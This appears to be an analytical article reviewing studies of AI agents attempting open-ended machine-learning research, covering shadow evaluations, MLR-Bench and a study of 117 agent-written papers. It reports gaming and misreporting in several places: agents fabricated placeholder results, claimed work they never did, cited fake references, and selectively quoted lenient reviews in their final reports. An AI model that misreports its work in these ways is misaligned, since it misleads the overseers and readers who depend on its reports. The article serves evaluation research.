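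The early rejections were based on experiments too small to justify them. If an experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops an idea after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ideas. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so weak tests eliminated the most ambitious ideas first and left the safest.

The agents' own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. On the TabPFN paper, one AI reviewer wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications until the paper was accurate but had little substance. The reviews also listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave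 them all similar weight.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, although every other reviewer disagreed.

Both agents seemed to underestimate how much they could do in the time they had. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the draft again. Agents also stop early in PostTrainBench, where the testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and so fail to account for their own ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

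The agents were excellent engineers but poor at writing papers and at following a written specification for six days. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, a rule that takes no judgement to follow, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The Personas paper had no charts in its main text, against 15 in the human authors' paper, and cited 16 references against 52. The agents acknowledged the rules early on and later ignored them. This instruction drift probably happened because they lost track of the rules as the scaffold condensed the record of a long run.

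### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

A weak scaffold could have caused some of these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. If the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper, then restarted the agent with the review.

This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It was trying different hypotheses for most of that time, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money was gone. That left a few hundred dollars for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and, in the team's judgement, no novel contribution.

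Kirgis and colleagues say that the rerun reproduced nearly all of the failures. The results support that claim for underpowered experiments and poor budgeting, since a researcher with $3,000 and six days should notice on the first day that the money will run out on the third. But GPT-5.6 Sol explored for much longer than Opus 4.8 had, and it found a real dataset, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. So settling too early may be more a problem with one model or scaffold than with agents in general.

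### How far two rejections go

The study consists of five runs: the two main ones, the GPT-5.6 Sol rerun, and two pilots with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning switched off. The original authors did not review the pilots, which the team thought too poor to send out. The two scored papers give little evidence of how often agents would succeed. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, and at that rate both papers would be rejected about half the time (0.7 × 0.7). An agent that succeeded three times in four would still fail both about 6% of the time. The evidence on how the agents failed is stronger, because the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and the same faults appeared on two unrelated questions.

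The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. In an aside he says he would leave out of a formal review, Africa writes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A blind reviewer would not have held that against it. However, several of the agents' AI reviewers, which had no competing paper, found many of the same faults. The team has also published its expert reviews and invites other specialists to judge the work, though it is withholding the logs and paper for the question whose source is still unpublished.

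No human researcher attempted either question in six days with $3,000, and the original researchers spent far longer and used far more computing time, so the study compares agents with the standard of a top conference, not with a person under the same limits. Kirgis and colleagues reply that each brief covered only one question from the original paper, that the agents left most of their budgets unspent, and that the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments, not the number. This reply is convincing for the Opus 4.8 runs but weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money.

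The OpenClaw bug forced the software to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its memory at each restart. The team thinks the memory loss mattered little, because the run with nearly three times as many restarts failed in the same ways. That is a reasonable guess, but one run of each is too few to confirm it.

The design also gave the agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its overconfident negative paper, but it does not explain why the agent gave up looking for something better on the second day.

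The core team has a public position in this debate. Its members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at runaway speed, and the study's findings suit that view. In AI as Normal Technology, their newsletter, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explain why open-ended research matters to the argument. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leave the rest alone, the whole goes faster by

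1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Speeding up 80% of the work a hundredfold makes the whole only 4.8 times as fast. But the remaining 20% may not be essential, and the team says it does not know how much of frontier AI development depends on questions like these two.

To guard against bias, the team recruited co-authors with other views and recorded their predictions first. Seven of the twelve had predicted that if the agents failed, the cause would be weak creativity and judgement. The log analysis then found this, though people reading logs tend to find what they expect. The team also reported results that went against expectations, such as the faultless engineering.

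### Creativity, judgement or lock-in

The co-authors agree on what the agents did but disagree on why. Some think the agents lacked creativity, others that they reasoned badly, and others that they showed "epistemic lock-in", an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is lock-in, a fresh copy of the model, with no record of the failed attempts, should find new approaches. If it is a lack of creativity, the fresh copy should run out of ideas at the same point. If it is poor judgement, stricter and better-ranked reviews should help, because the agent would know which fault to fix. The agents could have started fresh subagents to look for new approaches, but they rarely did, and the team did not test a fresh copy itself.

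The forced restarts were an accidental but poor version of the test, because each new session began by reading the project's files, which already contained the negative conclusion. The memory experiment by Li and colleagues is more informative. On the cryptography task, the copy of DeepSeek without memory of its failed attempt did better. Lock-in clearly affected that result, and it would be easy to check whether clearing the memory of a failed attempt also rescues a six-day project.

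### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a poor result from that model could reflect those limits, and the team is seeking fuller access. Some outside experts think a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* news story. After the pilots, the team had Fable 5 try to improve the scaffold, with little success.

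Two other tests of recent agents reached similar verdicts. Owen (2026) answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, citing early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. *Into the Unknown*, the larger test, uses 15 research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist described an unpublished next step from their own work and listed the conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. None of the 135 papers by nine agents met all the conditions for its research direction.

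That result is harsh partly because a paper must meet every condition. More worrying, 114 of the papers (84%) failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. The shadow evaluations found no such problems in their final drafts. One likely reason is that the scaffold included instructions for the main agent to double-check its subagents.

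### MLR-Bench

Unlike shadow evaluations, which supply the research question, the earlier benchmark *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has the agent choose its own. Its 201 tasks come from workshops at three leading conferences, and each is little more than a description of a workshop's themes. The agent thinks of an idea, writes a proposal, runs experiments and writes a paper, and two language models grade each stage out of 10.

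| Stage | Tasks | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | 7.7 to 8.1 across six models |
| Proposal | 201 | 7.5 to 8.2 across six models |
| Complete paper | 10 | 3.8 to 4.7 across three models |

On a quick reading, these scores show good ideas and bad execution, the reverse of the usual pattern. The execution was indeed bad. In 8 of the 10 tasks, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet based its reported results on made-up or placeholder data. When the code crashed, the agent often generated plausible numbers instead, even when its instructions forbade this. These were 2025 models, and the shadow evaluations suggest that the best agents have since improved a great deal in this respect.

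The scores for ideas are much less informative. Ministral-8B, a small model, averaged 7.7, and the best of the six models averaged 8.1. Because the scores barely separate a small model from the strongest ones of its day, they probably reward fluent, sensible-sounding text. An idea of under 200 words also takes little effort to write. In the shadow evaluations, the agent's problems began later, when it had to decide what to do about the first results.

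The scores are uncertain too. Chen, Xiong and colleagues had ten experienced reviewers score papers and found no statistically significant evidence that the model judges differed from people more than people differed from one another. But the two model judges often disagreed sharply. On complete papers by o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 2.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 5.7. They also ranked two scaffolds in opposite orders. The averages in the table hide these disagreements.

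### None of 117 papers

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents still less to start from. They got only the name of a field, such as compiler optimization or computer vision, and short guidelines on how to do research. Three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 per paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone, and then the three agents scored it with access to its code and logs.

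| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone (of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs (of 10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Contains fake references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited for the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work departs from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
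| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

When model reviewers saw only the manuscripts, they scored Claude Code's papers about as high as the average human submission to ICLR, another leading conference, which scored 5.42. Once they could also see the files, almost every paper fell below the acceptance threshold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. That conclusion is less authoritative than a verdict from specialists in each field, because it rests on model reviewers and on the team's own inspection, which checked integrity and deliberately did not assess novelty. But fabrication and thin evidence were so common that specialists would be unlikely to judge many of the papers good enough.

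Codex reported its work honestly but was too cautious. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, about half as many as Claude Code, and often labelled the result a pilot study. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, an average of 13.2, and followed its plans least faithfully. Planning more work than the time allows is a strategic error, but inventing the missing results is worse than planning too little or too much, because it hides the failure from anyone who reads only the paper.

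When the team reran Codex on faster GPUs, its score with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent lacked good experiments to run, which is consistent with the unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations.

### Why acceptance by peer review is weak evidence

Some developers have submitted agent-written papers for blind review at conferences. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a major language-processing conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main programme. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

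Kirgis and colleagues argue that such acceptances prove little because conference reviewing is so noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that the conference accepted roughly a quarter of submissions, and that a paper one committee rejected had about a one-in-six chance of acceptance by the other. A developer who submits three such papers has a 42% chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits ten has an 84% chance.

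The odds of acceptance are presumably worse for a paper as poor as the two in the shadow evaluations, and better at a workshop, where the bar is lower. But an agent's papers cost a few dollars each, and developers don't have to disclose rejections. Sakana AI disclosed how many papers it submitted, which makes its result easier to interpret than an acceptance reported without that number.

Review scores are noisy, and reviewers mostly judge the manuscript and rarely check the code. When Chen, Xiong and colleagues ran AI Scientist-v2 with o4-mini on their ten tasks, nearly all of its papers contained faked results and described methods that the code did not implement. The workshop paper may have been sound, and it may have come from a stronger model, but a good score from a reviewer who sees only the text is not enough to tell whether it was sound.

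Automated reviewers have the same blind spot, and some are also lenient. Zhang and colleagues had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer assess 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. Going by the text of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. Based on the NeurIPS figures, a second human committee would accept about 50% of the accepted papers and 17% of the rejected ones. The tool can tell good papers from bad to some extent, but it approves far too many. Both agents in the shadow evaluations quoted early praise from this reviewer in their final reports.
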